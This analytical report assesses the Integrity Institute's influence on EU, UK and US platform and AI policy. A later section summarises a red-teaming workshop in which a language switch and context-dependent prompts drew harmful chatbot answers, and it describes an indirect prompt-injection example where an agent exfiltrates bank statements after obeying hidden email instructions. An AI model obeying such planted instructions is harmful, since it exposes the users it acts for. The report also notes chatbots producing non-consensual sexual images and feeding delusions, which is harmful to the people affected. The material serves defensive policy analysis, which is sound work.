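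The first guide is most useful as operational advice from people who have done the job. It also acknowledges that users stop noticing familiar labels and that many reshare posts out of habit or to show which group they belong to. But it gives little evidence of how well each measure works, so a company that can adopt only two will have to choose largely on judgment. It also concentrates on free and partly free elections and leaves less free ones for later material.

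### What the European Commission took from the guides

The institute says its work has directly affected US bills and EU codes. Its best evidence is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). These advise platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU on how to reduce risks to elections, which the Digital Services Act requires them to do.

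The European Commission tells companies to draw on existing best practices and names the institute's election programme among several examples. The footnote links to the programme's main page, so the Commission isn't endorsing any particular step. In a second, more specific reference, the text it published on 26 March 2024 cited the institute's announcement of its second guide as "documented best practice" for working with third parties on measures to reduce election risks (European Commission, 2024).

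The version adopted on 26 April, at least as published on the EU's law website, has empty brackets in place of that second reference. A legal footnote in the same paragraph is also missing, so this is probably a publishing error rather than a decision to drop the institute.

The Integrity Institute describes the Commission as "extensively citing" its work, but the citations consist of two footnotes. In *European Commission Cites Integrity Institute in Its Elections Integrity Guidance*, Allen says the citation was unexpected and the institute had not coordinated with the Commission. However, the institute submitted its *Comments on DSA Election Risk Mitigation Guidelines* (2024) on 7 March, before the Commission published the final text. Allen's post has no date, but he was probably writing about the draft of 8 February, which already referred to the guides. If so, the Commission found the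 institute's work by itself, and the institute tried to influence the text only afterwards.

The most persuasive evidence of the Integrity Institute's influence is a phrase that the European Commission uses without a footnote. In its 2023 guide, the institute wrote that decision processes should be "consistent, repeatable and auditable, and produce well-documented decisions and outcomes". The Commission uses the same ten words about how platforms should respond to incidents during an election. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and Commission staff probably took the phrase from the guide or from the institute's comments, which repeated some of the guides' advice on escalating urgent cases. The institute can therefore fairly claim to have shaped at least one official recommendation.

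The two documents also agree on much else, though many of these ideas were already common in the field.

| | Institute's first guide | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | At least one accountable person; paid staff where the platform could affect an election | A dedicated, clearly identifiable team before each election |
| Outside groups | Build relationships at least a year ahead | Meet experts and civil society beforehand and keep in touch during the campaign |
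| Urgent decisions | Within an hour for a presidential candidate's new post | A rehearsed procedure involving senior leaders, with no fixed time limit |
| After the vote | Hold a review and decide which temporary measures to keep | Write a review covering response times and the reach of content acted on, and publish a version |

The institute had less success with its main proposals, which were measures that don't depend on what a post says, such as limiting engagement-based ranking, slowing viral spread and adding friction. In the adopted section on recommender systems, the Commission instead asks platforms to reduce the prominence of disinformation and limit the amplification of deceptive AI-generated content, which requires them to identify those posts first. The Commission does recommend giving users more control over their feeds, and it suggests prompts that urge people to read a post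 before sharing it, a mild form of friction. But it doesn't mention engagement-based ranking in the section.

The institute also worried that platforms would examine safety changes more closely than changes meant to increase growth. For example, a company might launch a new share button after briefly testing whether people use it, but require months of review before limiting the same button during an election. The button could add more risk than the limit removes. The Commission does want rigorous testing of measures that reduce risk, including their unintended effects, but it also wants regular assessment of recommender systems, which would catch some growth changes.

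CELE, a free-expression research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, did not share the institute's enthusiasm for slowing the spread of all content. Its *Submission on European Commission Consultation on the draft Digital Services Act* (2024) argued that virality is neither good nor bad in itself. It said the draft was right to link virality to content that threatens elections, because content that supports elections should spread widely. The adopted section on recommender systems no longer mentions virality, so the Commission may have moved further from the institute's position.

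CELE's objection has merit because a limit on sharing slows an accurate warning that a polling station has closed as much as a false one. The institute's approach makes the most sense in the last hours before a vote, when nobody can check claims fast enough, especially if the platform also promotes official information. When there is time to check, it is better to find out which warning is true.

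CELE also said researchers had found no evidence that disinformation had decided an election, and called the wider literature on its effects inconclusive. This counts against the institute's warning that social media posts can directly affect outcomes. It matters less for the advice on voter suppression, because someone who stays home after reading a post that falsely says the polls have closed loses their vote regardless of who wins.

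Even where the final text matches the institute's requests, it is hard to say who caused the change, because the European Commission received 77 responses, 34 from civil society organisations, and also met with platforms and outside groups.

### Helping the US Senate question technology executives

On 31 January 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned the chief executives of five social media companies about child safety. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that paedophile networks operated easily on Instagram and that Meta's systems recommended content soliciting child abuse material. The institute spent about a month preparing for the hearing, mostly out of public view.

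According to the Integrity Institute's *How We Helped with the Senate Hearing on Child Safety Online*, three members and three resident fellows helped write a briefing deck for Senate staff to guide senators' statements and questions. Twelve members and three resident fellows contributed to a public post on how platforms could protect children. Vaishnavi J, formerly head of youth policy at Meta, wrote an article about defences companies often use at hearings to avoid the main problem.

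After the hearing, more than ten members of the institute helped draft questions that senators could send to the executives in writing. Written questions suit this subject because a company has time to look up detailed figures that an executive can't be expected to recite in a live hearing. Allen, who wrote the institute's account, thought the answers could serve as an improvised risk assessment for child safety if the questions made it into the record.

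In the Integrity Institute's *Exploring the Depths of Online Safety* (2024), staff called the hearing productive overall, despite its limited time. This judgment doesn't cover the institute's effect on the hearing. Allen lists plenty of help from the institute but names no senator who used it and no bill that changed as a result. One could check for the institute's influence by comparing its suggested questions with the ones senators sent.

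The institute also says that staff and fellows have testified to the California Senate and the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Its work on the January 2024 hearing was not testimony, which puts a witness's argument on the public record under their own name. A briefing may shape a question without leaving any trace. A fellow who testifies may be speaking for another employer rather than for the institute.

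The claim about US bills therefore has much weaker support than the claim about EU guidance. To establish it, the institute would need to point to a bill, a passage that changed and some sign that its advice was the reason. The institute does follow legislation closely, but this doesn't show that it has changed any bills. Three visiting fellows, Theodora Skeadas, Arushi Saxena and David Evan Harris, analysed state and national technology bills and found that child safety was the most common subject. Since summer 2023, the Integrity Institute has also worked with Tech Policy Press and other organisations on a tracker of US technology policy.

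The institute reported no lobbying on its 2024 tax return, although it briefs Senate staff. US charity law defines lobbying narrowly, roughly as trying to influence specific legislation, and excludes comments to regulators and non-partisan analysis. Suggesting questions for a hearing needn't count if the institute doesn't ask anyone to support or oppose a bill. But the more the institute claims to have changed particular bills, the more it will need to explain how it did so without lobbying.

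### Advice on UK safety rules and EU data access

On 20 October 2025, the Integrity Institute responded to a consultation by Ofcom, the UK regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, on additional safety measures under the act. The act requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from other harmful material.

The institute's guide to platform data, *Platform Datasets*, is for researchers who want to use Article 40 of the DSA. The article requires very large platforms to give eligible researchers access to data that is already public on their services, and sets up a separate route for vetted researchers who need more. Outsiders have to request data they have never seen, but the institute's members have worked with such data and can help researchers understand what platforms hold, what is available through public APIs (the interfaces that let outside software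 request data) and how the two relate.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often teenagers see posts promoting extreme diets. A public API might supply the posts and the number of likes, but not how many teenagers saw them. The researcher needs records of views, grouped by age. Someone who knows that platforms usually keep such records can ask for those totals instead of downloading more posts.

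Under the institute's confidentiality rules, members can't describe a former employer's unpublished databases. Researchers would therefore still benefit if each platform published a catalogue of the data it holds, detailed enough for them to know what to request.

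## Work on generative AI, chatbots and AI agents

Members of the Integrity Institute have applied their social media experience to generative AI since early 2023. The institute's *Building Integrity into AI Systems* compares the rise of AI to that of social media platforms in the early 2000s. It argues that many of the obstacles to safe AI are ones that integrity workers have faced for years.

The comparison between AI companies and platforms is plausible because both release products to millions of people, some of whom misuse them in ways nobody planned for, and safety staff have to catch up. Members' advice for AI companies also resembles their advice for platforms. While designing a product, a company should work out who could misuse it and how. Before release, and regularly afterwards, it should have people try to make the product fail. Once the product is in use, people need a way to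 report harm to someone who can act on it. This advice rests mainly on professional judgement and analogy with platforms, not on data from AI companies.

The analogy works best when AI-generated material ends up on a social platform. It works less well for chatbots, and even less well for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user.

### What members expected in 2023

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, members held a writing session on what AI would mean for their work. In *Why AI May Make Integrity Jobs Harder*, Mehta, Amos and colleagues worried most about "post-hoc safety", meaning that companies were releasing AI so fast that users were doing the testing. They also expected people to use text, image and video generators for manipulation, and saw a risk that automation would displace human reviewers and that employees might paste trade secrets or personal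 data into chatbots. They warned executives not to add AI to the workload of existing safety teams without paying for training.

Events in January 2026 supported the concern about late safety work. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexualised images of people who had not consented, and institute members later cited Grok as a commercial product with insufficient protections.

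Parts of the essay are out of date. Mehta and colleagues wanted technologists to present AI as a tool for checking work rather than doing it, but by early 2026 the US government was asking how to secure agents that act on their own. The essay also mentions addiction only once, in a list, and doesn't mention children or sexual deepfakes, which both became important subjects for the institute.

### A sexualised deepfake on Instagram

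In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, Meta's automated system flagged the post the following day. Two users reported it and one of them appealed, but no human reviewed it. That user then appealed to the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, though its wider recommendations do not. Meta's staff looked at the video only after this second appeal, and left it up for adults.

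Nine Integrity Institute members sent the Oversight Board a comment, *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review*, which argued that Meta had treated a question of consent as a question of nudity. They said that hiding the video from teenagers did nothing for the woman it imitated. They wanted a human to review such reports within hours, and Meta to stop recommending a reported post until it was reviewed. If a report said that a post showed a real person without consent, they wanted Meta to presume that this was true unless the poster could show otherwise.

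They also suggested ways to prevent such posts, including limits on new accounts and prompts that ask users to reconsider before posting. They supported the prompts with data from Instagram, which had reported that when it sent about a million in one week, users deleted or changed their content half the time. But somebody who posts a sexual fake on purpose is probably harder to dissuade than the average user. Most of the other proposals rest on members' experience of running enforcement systems. That includes their advice not to rely on software that detects AI-generated content, which they considered too error-prone at Meta's scale.

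On 23 June 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video and accepted several ideas from the members' comment. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), last updated on 22 September, says the company would comply with the ruling but does not commit it to any of the three new recommendations.

| Members' proposal | The Board's response | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Remove such posts instead of restricting them to adults | Agreed, and ordered removal | Would comply for this video |
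| Presume non-consent when a report says the post depicts a real person without consent | Narrower: treat signs of AI-generated sexualised impersonation as evidence of non-consent | Not "operationally feasible" in the form proposed |
| Let trusted friends, relatives or charity workers report for a victim | Recommended for accounts the user has designated | Assessing; hard to verify who has permission |
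| Add a separate reporting option for impersonation | Recommended worldwide, for sexualised impersonation | Assessing |
| Let people register their faces so that Meta can find fakes | Rejected because of privacy, surveillance and bias | – |

The members had raised the same concerns about face registration themselves, and had proposed it only as an opt-in system with independent audits.

Meta objected that treating AI generation as a sign of non-consent could lead it to remove images that people had willingly shared of themselves. This is a reasonable objection to a rule covering all sexual AI images, but not to the Board's narrower proposal about impersonating real people, since someone who posts an AI image of herself isn't impersonating anyone. Meta's worry about false reports is harder to answer. Under the members' presumption, a hostile user could get a consensual image removed by alleging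 that it was not consensual, at least until the poster produced proof.

The members wrote that users had reported the video as a non-consensual AI impersonation and that Meta had ignored this. But according to the Oversight Board, both users reported it for pornography, and the claim about impersonation came in the appeal to the Board. Meta may therefore never have received the information the members accused it of ignoring. If so, the case for a separate reporting option is even stronger, because a report filed under "pornography" doesn't prompt a reviewer to ask about consent.

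The members also blamed Meta's narrow definition of "intimate". But Meta told the Board that it would have removed the video if the woman had reported it herself, because her clothing already counted as near nudity under its policy on intimate images. The obstacle in this case was the lack of a sign of non-consent that Meta would accept, not the definition.

It is hard to credit the institute with the result. The Board received 13 comments that met its terms. One of them, listed in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), came from WITNESS, a human rights organisation that also asked for a presumption of non-consent, human review and a separate reporting option. WITNESS also says in *Consent at the Centre* that the ruling matches its advice. The Board had already recommended in 2024 that Meta treat AI generation as a signal of non-consent. The ruling is better evidence that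 the members' views were common among experts than that their comment changed the outcome.

### Labels for AI content in the EU

Eleven members responded on 7 October 2025 to a European Commission consultation on transparency under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Agence Europe's *European Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines on AI transparency obligations* sets out the duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems must tell people when they are dealing with AI and add machine-readable markings to AI-generated content. Organisations that use the systems must tell people when they are seeing a deepfake.

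CADE's *European Commission launches public consultation on AI transparency guidelines* reports that the Commission wanted real-world use cases. The Integrity Institute's *Response to European Commission’s Consultation on Transparency Requirements for Certain AI Systems* (2025) explains that members offered examples of new technologies that might fall under the requirements. Such examples help because it isn't always clear what the law covers. For instance, if a tool translates a politician's speech and reproduces her voice in the new language, a regulator has to decide whether listeners need a warning that the voice is synthetic.

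On 8 May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines and invited comments until 3 June. Its *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026) says the draft took earlier responses into account, but that statement covers all respondents and does not show that the Institute's members changed the draft.

The Instagram case shows that labels can do little about some harms. The members told the Oversight Board that watermarks cover only commercial models whose makers comply, and that people can download open models and remove their safeguards. Even a perfect label would not have helped the woman in the video, because people seeing it harmed her whether or not they knew it was fake.

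### Chatbots and young people's mental health

With chatbots, harm may come from the product's own replies instead of another user's post. *AI Chatbots and Youth Mental Health*, by Jay, Davis and colleagues, reviews research on how chatbots built on large language models affect young people and makes recommendations for integrity teams. It reports that 70% of US teenagers used ChatGPT and 15% used it for some form of companionship.

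The first figure looks too high for ChatGPT alone, since a 2025 Pew survey cited by AJMC, a health care journal, found that 64% of teenagers had ever used any AI chatbot. The second depends heavily on what counts as companionship. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports three in four teenagers, but includes emotional support and conversations about mental health. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* uses a narrower measure and reports that 13% of people under 18 have used chatbots for mental health advice.

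None of these figures shows that chatbots make young people ill. Cause and effect are especially hard to tell apart here. eMHIC's *Safeguarding youth and adolescents in the age of AI chatbots* describes a UK charity's research in which 12% of children who used chatbots said they did so because they had no one else to talk to. If a survey found that heavy users were lonelier, loneliness could have led them to the chatbot, the chatbot could have taken time away from friends, or both. To separate the two, researchers would need to follow children from before they started using chatbots, or encourage a randomly chosen group to use them less.

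eMHIC, an international mental health network, also summarises slides by the institute on the subject. The institute's advice is that chatbots should add to human contact and professional care without replacing them, that companies should design for children's stage of development, and that young people and their carers should learn how AI works. It considers young people with mental health problems especially vulnerable when they seek support from chatbots that nobody built for the purpose. Most of this is sensible caution that doesn't need proof of cause. Some later evidence supports the advice about professional care. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* describes more than 3,100 test exchanges with five AI therapy apps. The apps were often no safer than general chatbots, but those that involved licensed professionals did better.

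The review builds on work that Integrity Institute members did with the Generative Identity Initiative, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a separate US think tank. Eric Davis led the project and co-wrote the review. Omidyar Network funded the project and also gave money to the Integrity Institute. But the project studied how chatbots might affect social cohesion among people of all ages.

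*The Generative Identity Initiative* (Tran, 2024) presents the IST working group's conclusions. People tend to treat a chatbot that sounds caring as a person and trust it like a friend. They can then overlook the regulation, professional standards and accountability that make it reasonable to trust a doctor or a bank. A chatbot that agrees with everything also gives its user less practice in handling disagreement. These are expert arguments about what may happen, and the group listed 27 subjects for further research. Its policy ideas include borrowing rules from gambling and having US medical regulators judge a chatbot by how people use it, not by what its maker intended. A companion app that thousands of people treat as a therapist could then face rules for therapy products.

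Institute members have also helped test chatbots. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop at TrustCon, a trust and safety conference, where participants tried to get harmful answers from chatbots acting as a therapist and a history tutor. The models consistently refused openly dangerous requests but missed danger that depended on context. One participant, playing someone with depression, asked for the tallest buildings in New York, and the chatbot listed them. When another participant switched from English to Spanish, a model that had kept to appropriate limits began to give unsolicited advice on infidelity.

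The workshop's examples can't show how often an ordinary teenager would get such answers. But Common Sense Media found a similar pattern in its own tests of leading chatbots in 2025. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they still could not safely deal with the full range of mental health problems.

### What changes when the conversation is private

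On Instagram, a friend of the woman saw the video and reported it. Normally only the user sees a conversation with a chatbot, so only the user can report it, and they may not think anything is wrong. In a Stanford study of people who had fallen into delusional spirals with chatbots, most believed their chatbot was sentient. A reporting button would probably have done little for them while they believed this.

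Privacy also makes the scale of harm harder to measure. The institute has asked social media companies to publish random samples of public posts, but an AI company could not publish random private conversations without exposing its users. Tech Policy Press reports that researchers have relied partly on chat logs that people donated after AI-related psychosis. These logs can show how a conversation went wrong, but not how common the problem is, because people who had no trouble have no reason to donate. Tran proposed data trusts, independent bodies that would hold sensitive conversations and control researchers' access to them. That seems more promising than asking companies to publish samples.

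The commercial incentive carries over from social media. A company that measures success by time spent has a reason to make its chatbot agreeable, just as engagement-based ranking gives a platform a reason to promote provocative posts. But integrity teams are used to judging one post at a time, and emotional reliance can build up over months of messages that would each look harmless to a moderator. A safety team would have to look for changes across a person's conversations, which means monitoring that person more closely.

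Age-appropriate design also carries over to chatbots, including private default settings and clear reminders that the user is talking to software. It would still leave many people out. Tran says the head of the companion chatbot Replika has said that most of its users are 35 or older.

### Agents that act for users

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, asked for advice on securing AI agents. It asked about threats, security practices, and ways to test agents and to limit and monitor what they do. The answers could inform CAISI's technical guidelines and evaluations, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026). Integrity Institute members Theodora Skeadas, Leah Ferentinos, Rohit Poduval and Maggie Engler wrote the institute's *Response to CAISI Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*.

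Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 930 comments by the March deadline. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, another think tank, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarised the filings they found noteworthy and did not list the Integrity Institute's. NIST was still developing its guidance when they wrote in June, and with so many comments, any effect of the members' response would be hard to detect.

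The filings show where social media experience helps and where it falls short. The respondents were most concerned about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise her email, and the agent forwards her bank statements to a stranger because it follows hidden instructions in one of the messages.

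A platform's usual defences would work poorly against this. The institute's members recommend restricting new or untrusted accounts, but here software that the victim has authorised sends the email from her own account. She may not find out for weeks, which would be too late for a reporting channel to help. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

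The institute's preference for design over moderation is more useful here. Some filings cited attacks that got past models' own defences more than 90% of the time, and several companies wanted a fixed control outside the model. In the example, the email program could refuse to send attachments to a new address until the user approved, whatever the agent had read. This resembles limiting a share button instead of judging each post. It also has a similar drawback, because an agent that asks permission for everything saves its user little work. Several companies therefore wanted human approval only for actions with serious consequences. For other actions, a safety team would need a record of what the agent read and did, and a way to undo its actions. The filings described standards for such records as underdeveloped.
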